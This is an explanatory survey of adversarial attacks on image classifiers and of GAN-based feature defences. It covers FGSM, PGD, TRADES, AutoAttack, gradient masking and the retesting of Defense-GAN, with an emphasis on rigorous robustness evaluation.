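# Adversarial defences that regularise a classifier's features with a generative adversarial game

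## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the GAN game

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Modern classifiers are very accurate on ordinary pictures, but someone who knows the network can usually make it err by changing the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. A picture altered in this way is an adversarial example, and a defence is a training method or added component meant to prevent the error. One family of defences borrows an idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. While the classifier learns its task, a second network learns to guess from the classifier's internal activations whether somebody has altered the input, and the classifier's training penalises it when that guess is right. The penalty is meant to remove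 any trace of the alteration from the activations, so that the classifier gives the same answer with or without it.

The classifier's features are the activations of a chosen inner layer. The last layer turns them into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a single picture is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

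### The perturbation budget and the attacker's knowledge

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by moving each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Write $x$ for the unmodified picture (the natural example) and $y$ for its correct class. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, limited in size, that makes the classifier err on $x+\delta$. The usual limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any single pixel value may change, though all of them may change at once. Papers generally call the resulting picture adversarial even if the classifier still gets it right, a convention that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) state explicitly in *Adversarial examples in the physical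 world*. Natural accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a specified attack and budget.

A budget has to be stated with its pixel scale, because a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1. Most of the literature uses two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and a common budget is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and a common budget is 8/255 on the same scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any picture uniformly grey, so a high accuracy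 claimed at such a budget is evidence of a weak test.

The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and weights, and can therefore compute gradients through it. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, also make the usual assumption that computing power is limited, so the attacker can run an iterative search but cannot try every perturbation. If the defence includes a detector or a preprocessing step, a white-box attack designed against the whole system is called an adaptive attack. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and typically computes the perturbation on a different network, hoping that it transfers to the target model.

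### FGSM, BIM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy traced the weakness to something fairly mundane, the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The change per pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however large the picture is, while the shift grows with the number of pixels. This suggested a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

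$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ the weights. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient. The sign function then discards its size and keeps only, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening raises the loss.

Let an image have three pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, $x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5)$, and let a two-class logistic classifier have weights $w = (2, -3, 1)$ and bias $-0.5$. The score is $1.2 - 0.9 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.3$, which gives class 1, the correct class, a probability of 0.574. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is $-(1-0.574)\,w$, about $(-0.85, 1.28, -0.43)$, with signs $(-,+,-)$. With a budget of 0.1, the FGSM step gives $x' = (0.5, 0.4, 0.4)$. The new score is $1.0 - 1.2 + 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the probability of class 1 falls to 0.426 and the classifier picks the wrong class.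 The score moved by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with weights of the same average size, a budget of about 0.0001 would move the score by the same amount.

For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, and changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so a single large step can overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation.

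The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big\}.$$

The clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its natural value and inside the valid pixel range. Kurakin and colleagues used the 0-to-255 scale with a step size of $\alpha = 1$ and ran $\min(\epsilon+4,\,1.25\epsilon)$ steps, or 10 steps when $\epsilon = 8$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the standard form from Mądry and colleagues, applies the same update but starts from a random point within the $\epsilon$ budget. An evaluator may restart it several times and keep the worst result for the classifier.

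PGD could in principle overestimate a network's robustness, because the loss is a highly irregular function of the pixels and a local search may stop at a poor maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found many distinct maxima with nearly equal loss. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that uses only gradients. They have no proof, and they concede that isolated higher maxima may exist. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are informative. Under gradient masking they are not, and a weak model can pass the PGD test, which is one reason evaluators now add AutoAttack, a fixed battery of attacks.

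### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If attacks take little compute, the obvious remedy is to train on them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave equal weight to the loss on natural examples and the loss on FGSM examples, which they regenerated as the weights changed. The error of their MNIST network on FGSM examples at a budget of 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same size, which left the error at 86.2% when each pixel moved by plus or minus the full budget, and at 90.4% when the noise was uniform. A random perturbation has, on average, no component along the weights, so training on noise rarely exposes the network to the directions that increase its error.

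Mądry and colleagues put this on a firmer footing by stating what the training should achieve:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on its output. Each update takes a small batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this last step by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions fail for real networks, because the loss has kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

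If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small, no perturbation within the budget could succeed. The robustness gained from training therefore depends on how closely the inner attack approximates that maximum. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. Network capacity also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD collapsed to predicting a single class.

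Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with 7-step PGD at a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, had a natural accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained only on natural examples. Its white-box robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so testing only with FGSM would have made the same network look about ten points more robust.

### TRADES and the price of invariance

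The fall in natural accuracy prompted Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, to split the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a point where its decision changes. Reducing one can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, because a different label is always within reach. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so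 its robust error is lower. This matters for feature defences because features that never change are perfectly invariant to perturbation but useless for telling classes apart, so something else in the loss has to keep them informative.

The training method that came out of this analysis, TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on natural examples and adds a penalty for any difference between the prediction on a natural example and the prediction on its perturbed copy:

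$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhang and colleagues wrote the penalty with a general multi-class loss and used cross-entropy in their experiments. Later restatements, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), use the KL form. The cross-entropy and KL forms differ only by the entropy of one of the predictions. The attack inside TRADES maximises this penalty, so it never uses the correct label. It has to start from a small random perturbation of $x$, because at $x'=x$ the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

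The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance. For a mid-sized network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, trained and attacked at a budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, with 20-step PGD as the attack, Zhang and colleagues report:

| $1/\lambda$ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $1/\lambda$ from 3 to 5 lowers natural accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by only one. With a larger network and $1/\lambda = 6$, TRADES reached 84.92% natural and 56.61% robust accuracy, while the model of Mądry and colleagues had 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack settings. This makes TRADES a demanding baseline for any defence that adds a second network, because it already enforces a form of invariance on the output probabilities without one.

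### The GAN game and what a discriminator measures

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game for a different purpose, the production of realistic images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into pictures. A discriminator $D$ receives a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. They play

$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

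Training alternates between one or a few discriminator steps and one generator step. Early on, when the generated pictures are poor, the discriminator classifies them as fake with near certainty. The term $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is then nearly flat, so the generator gets little gradient. The standard fix is to train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient at the start.

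What makes the game useful for defences is that its best discriminator has a closed form. At a point where the data have density $p$ and the generated pictures density $q$, the discriminator's payoff is $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$, and the maximum lies at

$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

The optimal discriminator therefore gives the relative density of the two populations at each point. Substituting it into the game's objective gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)$, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that JSD compares each distribution with an intermediate one shared by both. The divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

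Now replace "training data or generated" with "natural or perturbed", the binary source label, and feed the discriminator a balanced mixture. Its average cross-entropy loss is minus half the value of the game, so at the optimum

$$\text{loss} = \log 2 - \mathrm{JSD}.$$

If the features reveal nothing about the source, the discriminator's best guess is always 50%, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the features justify 80% certainty throughout, the loss is $-(0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2)$, about 0.50 nats, which leaves a divergence of 0.19. If they identify the source with certainty, the loss is zero. The loss changes slowly near its maximum of $\log 2$, so 0.50 can look close to 0.69 even though the discriminator is right 80% of the time.

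All of this holds for the optimal discriminator, which training does not reach in practice. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that any other discriminator gives only a lower bound on the divergence. A loss of 0.69 during training may mean that the features contain no trace of the attack, or equally that the discriminator is too small or has fallen behind the classifier. The training curve alone cannot distinguish these cases. Training a fresh, stronger discriminator on the frozen features would give better evidence.

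### From images to features

The step from pictures to features came from domain adaptation, the problem of training a classifier on one kind of data (the source domain) and using it on another (the target domain) for which no labels exist. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, mention synthetic images as the source and real photographs as the target, or reviews of films and reviews of books. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor feeds both a label predictor, which learns the task from source examples, and a domain classifier, which learns to tell from the features which domain an example came from. With $L_y$ for the label loss and $L_d$ for the domain classifier's loss, the feature extractor trains to lower

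$$L_y - \lambda L_d$$

while the domain classifier trains to lower $L_d$. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in TRADES. A gradient reversal layer, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), lets a single backward pass serve both aims.) Ganin and colleagues themselves note the kinship with GANs: the measure of discrepancy is much the same, and only the thing it compares has changed. One difference in the mechanics is easy to overlook. In a GAN the data stay fixed and the generator moves its own distribution towards them, whereas here both populations pass through the same feature extractor and both can move.

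The theory behind the method, due to Ben-David and colleagues, measures the gap between two domains by how well a classifier can separate them. If the best separating classifier has error $e$, the estimated distance is $2(1-2e)$: zero at chance, 1.2 when the classifier is right 80% of the time, and 2 when it is never wrong. With high probability the error on the target domain then satisfies

$$R_T \le R_S + \hat d + \beta + (\text{terms that shrink as the samples grow}),$$

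where $R_S$ is the error measured on the source sample, $\hat d$ the distance between the two samples, and $\beta$ at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both domains. Ganin and colleagues lower the first two terms by training. Nothing in the game controls $\beta$, and this gap in the argument is a serious one for defences. Imagine two equally common classes, cats and dogs, and an attack that gives every cat the features of a dog and every dog the features of a cat. The overall distribution of features has not changed at all, so the discriminator sits at chance with a loss of 0.69, and yet every attacked picture gets the wrong label. The bound is not violated, because $\beta$ has gone up to 1. TRADES would punish such a swap heavily, since it compares each picture with its own perturbed copy, where a discriminator of this plain kind compares only two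 crowds.

*Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) explicitly applies domain adaptation to adversarial examples. Natural examples form the source domain, and the target domain contains, for each natural example, a point within the budget around it with the same label. The analogy is good in that both problems require features that are useful for the task and insensitive to a nuisance. Because each perturbed image keeps its label, the classifier can train on it directly, which is an advantage over ordinary domain adaptation and also works against the swap just described. However, the attacker computes adversarial examples from the current weights, so each update changes the target domain, which stays fixed in ordinary domain adaptation. Features that hide the perturbations of one attack may still reveal those of a stronger one, and the bound covers only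 the distribution produced by the training attack.

### Three uses of a GAN in a defence

Defences labelled "GAN-based" have little in common beyond the training game. In some, a generator learns what natural images look like and cleans each test input by producing a similar image, which the classifier receives in place of the original. Liu and colleagues class such methods as protective shells and object that they usually assume an attacker who cannot see the shell, an assumption that earlier attacks had already defeated. Defense-GAN is the standard example. Zhang and colleagues list it among defences that rely on gradient masking and give its robust accuracy on MNIST as 55% under an attack designed to get around the masking, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.005. Their TRADES model had a robust accuracy of 99.46% at that distance, though under a different white-box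 attack.

A generator can also produce the attacks. It takes a natural image and outputs a perturbation within the budget, training to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier trains to lower it. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, with the generator replacing PGD in the inner step. One forward pass takes less computation than ten or twenty gradient steps, but the classifier trains only on perturbations the generator has learned to make.

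In the remaining arrangement, the classifier itself acts as the generator, producing features or logits, and the discriminator acts as a regulariser, adding a term to the loss that constrains what the classifier learns. *A3T* (Erraqabi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with earlier work by Metzen and colleagues, who attached a similar network to a classifier but trained it separately and used it only to detect attacks. A detector does not make the classifier itself more robust, whereas a regulariser changes the classifier's weights and can be discarded after training. The deployed model is then an ordinary network, so a white-box attacker can run PGD on it directly, with no generator or filter to get past.

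## How robustness to white-box attacks is measured

A classifier's true robustness is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, which may miss perturbations that do cause errors. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and running further attacks can only lower that bound.

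*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains why nobody computes a classifier's true robustness directly. It is exactly defined and could in principle be measured by trying every perturbation, but there are far too many. Random testing is a poor substitute because it is likely to miss rare faults that an attacker would search for. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defence's designer therefore has to show that no attack succeeds, while a single successful attack is enough to refute the defence.

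Several attacks together give a tighter bound on robust accuracy if the evaluator combines their results picture by picture. Suppose a test set has ten pictures, and one attack fools the classifier on pictures 1 to 4 and another on pictures 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they give 40%, because six pictures have a known adversarial example.

For a few networks, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. Such proofs are difficult to obtain on CIFAR-10. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a small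 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured 32.64% at 8/255, but its natural accuracy is only 44.73%. The defences that use a discriminator have no such proof, so the evidence for their robustness depends on the strength of the attacks used to test them.

### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

Someone who runs PGD has to choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of random restarts and the loss to maximise. A poor choice of any of these makes the model look stronger than it is.

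Papers advertise the number of attack steps more than any other setting, but it means little on its own. With a step size of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, 20 steps move a pixel by at most 0.02, so an attack that starts at the natural image cannot reach the edge of a 0.031 budget. Very large steps overshoot good adversarial examples. Croce and Hein ran a momentum version of PGD for 1,000 steps, with seven step sizes, on the models of Mądry and colleagues and on TRADES. The loss generally levelled off after a few iterations, at a value that depended on the step size.

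Restarts help because the loss has many local maxima, but they can require a lot of computation. One of the evaluations that Croce and Hein checked had used 200 steps and 180 restarts, and it gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%. Their own set of attacks gave 52.84% with much less computation. Saving computation doesn't justify a weak test, though. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model is no more robust than another just because an equally successful attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

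The choice of loss can matter most. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit and $p_i$ the probability of class $i$. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, every coefficient in this sum is close to zero. Take a two-class network with logits 2 and 1. The sum has a single term, whose coefficient is the wrong class's probability of 0.269, so the attack has a direction to follow. Now multiply all the logits by 200. The network gives the same answer to every picture as before, but the coefficient shrinks to about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD stays where it started.

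This happens in practice. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, with a natural accuracy of 81.30%, at a budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left it at 79.67%, which would be a sensational result if it were real. With a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the same attack procedure brought the model down to 41.16%. (Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they had not fallen into this trap.)

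One alternative is the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, $-z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$, which becomes positive exactly when the classifier errs. It avoids the saturation of the softmax but still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference of logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits and DLR is short for "difference of logits ratio". For logits 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the value is −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if one multiplies the logits by 200.

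Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the margin loss. Changing only the loss therefore lowered the measured robustness by 4.42 points, which is more than the improvement many papers claim for a new defence.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A model shows gradient masking when its gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial examples that exist within the budget. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the design of the defence makes this inevitable, which can happen in three ways. The defence may contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may act at random, so that the gradient from one run does not apply to the next. Or it may involve such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes during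 backpropagation. They also mention masking that a network learns during training, when its gradients come to point in the wrong direction. Learned masking is the main concern for a defence that only adds a discriminator's term to the loss, since the finished classifier has no rounding, randomness or long loop.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it.

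Several warning signs can be found without running a new attack, by comparing numbers that a careful paper already reports. An iterative attack should beat a single-step attack at the same budget, as PGD beat FGSM on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. If FGSM does more damage, the iterative search is probably getting stuck. Transferred attacks should not do better than white-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, including copying perturbations from another network. Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, failed this check. Combined with adversarial training, it was claimed to have 80% white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, but perturbations from a different model lowered its accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues lowered it to 30% by using a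 smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

Another sign is accuracy under attack that exceeds natural accuracy. Athalye and colleagues do not list it, but it follows from the definition. The perturbation budget always allows an attacker to leave the image unchanged, so a competent attacker can never cause fewer errors than the classifier makes on unperturbed images. If accuracy rises under attack, the perturbations are helping the classifier, perhaps because the gradient points the wrong way or because the network has learned to recognise the pattern that this particular attack leaves.

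An attacker with an unlimited budget could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it stays above zero, or if the curve of accuracy against budget flattens out early, the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to the size of the perturbation. The attack is equally suspect if testing 100,000 or more random points within the budget finds errors where the gradient search found none.

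Passing all these checks does not prove that the gradients are sound, and Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case. The checks are easy enough to automate, however, and *Auto-ART* (2026) includes some of them in a screening stage before the main attacks. One applies a threshold of 0.15 to the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results.

### What AutoAttack adds

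Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators do not choose the attack settings. It runs four attacks with fixed parameters and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget so that the search can cover the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy. The other uses a form of the DLR loss that targets a chosen wrong class, and it repeats the search for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

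The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, instead of the highest loss within a given budget. It uses the gradients of the logits, and often works where the gradient of the loss has vanished. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that lower the classifier's margin, and stops after 5,000 queries. It is included to identify models whose misleading gradients make the other three attacks fail.

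The following CIFAR-10 figures from Croce and Hein show why testing a defence with one attack is not enough. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.031 for TRADES and k-winners-take-all. Feature scattering is a variant of adversarial training. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output change abruptly as the input changes. The last row is for a network that was trained without adversarial training and uses a different loss from the usual softmax cross-entropy.

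| Model | Natural | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Earlier claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
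| Replaced softmax loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

For the first two models, the gradient attacks agree to within about two points, and Square is weaker, as expected, because it has less information about the model. Feature scattering appears more robust than TRADES under the cross-entropy loss but far less robust under the DLR loss. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square, a black-box attack, beats every white-box attack, which is the classic sign of gradient masking. FAB finds no adversarial examples for this model, and the combined robust accuracy is lower than the accuracy under any single attack because the attacks succeed on different images.

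Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty for eight. On MNIST, Square was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine models. The model from Mądry and colleagues, for example, had a robust accuracy of 90.57% under either version of APGD but 88.56% under Square. Square does not use gradients, so defences tested mainly on MNIST with gradient attacks may be less robust than those tests suggest. Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to networks with random components by averaging the gradient over 20 runs, and seven of nine such results fell by more than ten points.

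AutoAttack was introduced as the minimum test for a new defence, explicitly not as a definitive one. It has kept that role, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely regarded as the most reliable benchmark.

### Detectors and preprocessing need an adaptive attack

AutoAttack treats the model as a single function from images to logits, which may not describe a defence with extra parts. If the defence cleans the image first, the attacker needs gradients through the cleaning step, and these may be missing or useless. If it includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, a successful adversarial example must both be misclassified and pass as natural. An attack that ignores the detector may find only examples that the detector catches and miss others that would get past it.

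Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, which target whatever seems to protect the system. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call robustness to such an attacker a bare minimum. Some defences fail even against that attacker. Athalye and colleagues examined a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's features sit among those of its neighbours. They ignored the detector and attacked the classifier, seeking only high-confidence errors. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the adversarial examples as natural, compared with 98% of unmodified pictures.

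By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though almost all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. Their attacks required no new tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other evaluations left out a preprocessing step that the attack could have included.

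A subtler fault is a loss that does not match the attacker's goal. Suppose an attacker facing a detector maximises the sum of two scores, one that is positive when the classifier errs and one that is positive when the detector misses the attack. A perturbation with scores of 5 and −1 has a total of 4, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 has a total of 1. Maximising the sum selects the first, which the detector catches, although the second fools both the classifier and the detector. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect optimiser would return a failed attack. The attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a natural image of another class and searching for a perturbation that gives the input the same features as that image. A detector that reads those features then has little to detect, and Tramèr and colleagues found the approach effective against many detectors.

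They also warn that combining a defence with adversarial training, as thermometer encoding does, often gives less robustness than adversarial training alone if the attack used in training is weak. They conclude more broadly that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. A defence that discards its discriminator after training is easier to evaluate, because AutoAttack applies directly to the remaining classifier, though the evaluator still has to look for gradient masking that the network may have learned. A defence that keeps the discriminator as a detector needs an adaptive attack designed for it.

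### Defense-GAN and its retest

Defense-GAN illustrates most of these problems in a single system. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, first train a GAN on natural pictures. The set of all images that its generator $G$ can produce from a noise vector $z$ is the generator's range. For each picture $x$ to be classified, the system searches for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

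and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. The search is itself gradient descent, with 200 steps from each of ten random starting points in the main experiments. The idea is that the generator has seen only natural images and cannot reproduce an adversarial perturbation, so the projection onto its range removes it.

The claimed results were striking. Samangouei and colleagues tested four MNIST classifiers, which they labelled A to D, with FGSM at a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale and with the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation through a penalty and has no fixed budget. Their paper also has a black-box test, in which FGSM perturbations come from either of two substitute networks:

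| Classifier | No attack | White-box FGSM | White-box Carlini–Wagner | Black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 93.1%, 91.4% |
| B | 96.2% | 95.6% | 91.6% | 90.6%, 88.4% |
| C | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 93.6%, 92.2% |
| D | 99.2% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.7%, 91.6% |

Two results in the table match the warning signs. FGSM lowers every classifier's accuracy by at least five points more when it uses a substitute network than when it has full knowledge of the system. The Carlini–Wagner attack leaves three of the four classifiers above 98% accuracy, even though it has no hard limit on the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the robustness to the difficulty of computing gradients, which they considered a strength of the defence. The attacker has to unroll the search and pass the gradient back through all 200 steps, and they expected this to become prohibitive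 as the number of steps grew. They noted that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. In their black-box tests on another classifier, however, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.8% when the number of steps increased from 400 to 1,600, because a closer fit to the picture retains some of the perturbation. So the extra steps seem to have hindered the computation of gradients more than they improved the cleaning.

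Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN's principle and its implementation separately. To test the principle, they looked for adversarial examples within the generator's range, which a perfect projection would leave unchanged. They found one for every picture they tried, with an average perturbation of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the same kind of classifier without a defence. (These are Euclidean distances divided by the number of pixels, and 0.0019 corresponds to an ordinary distance of about 1.45.) A Defense-GAN that worked exactly as intended would therefore have a robust accuracy of zero against a perturbation less than one and a half times as large as the one needed to fool an undefended network.

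The real system projects imperfectly because its search stops at a nearby image. This small error was enough to spoil the adversarial examples that lay in the range. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the system as built, using an approximation because the search's gradient was unusable. Accuracy fell to 55% with perturbations of at most 0.0051 on the same scale, an ordinary distance of about 4. Other models' results at "0.005", such as the TRADES figure, are comparable only if they also use distances divided by the number of pixels.

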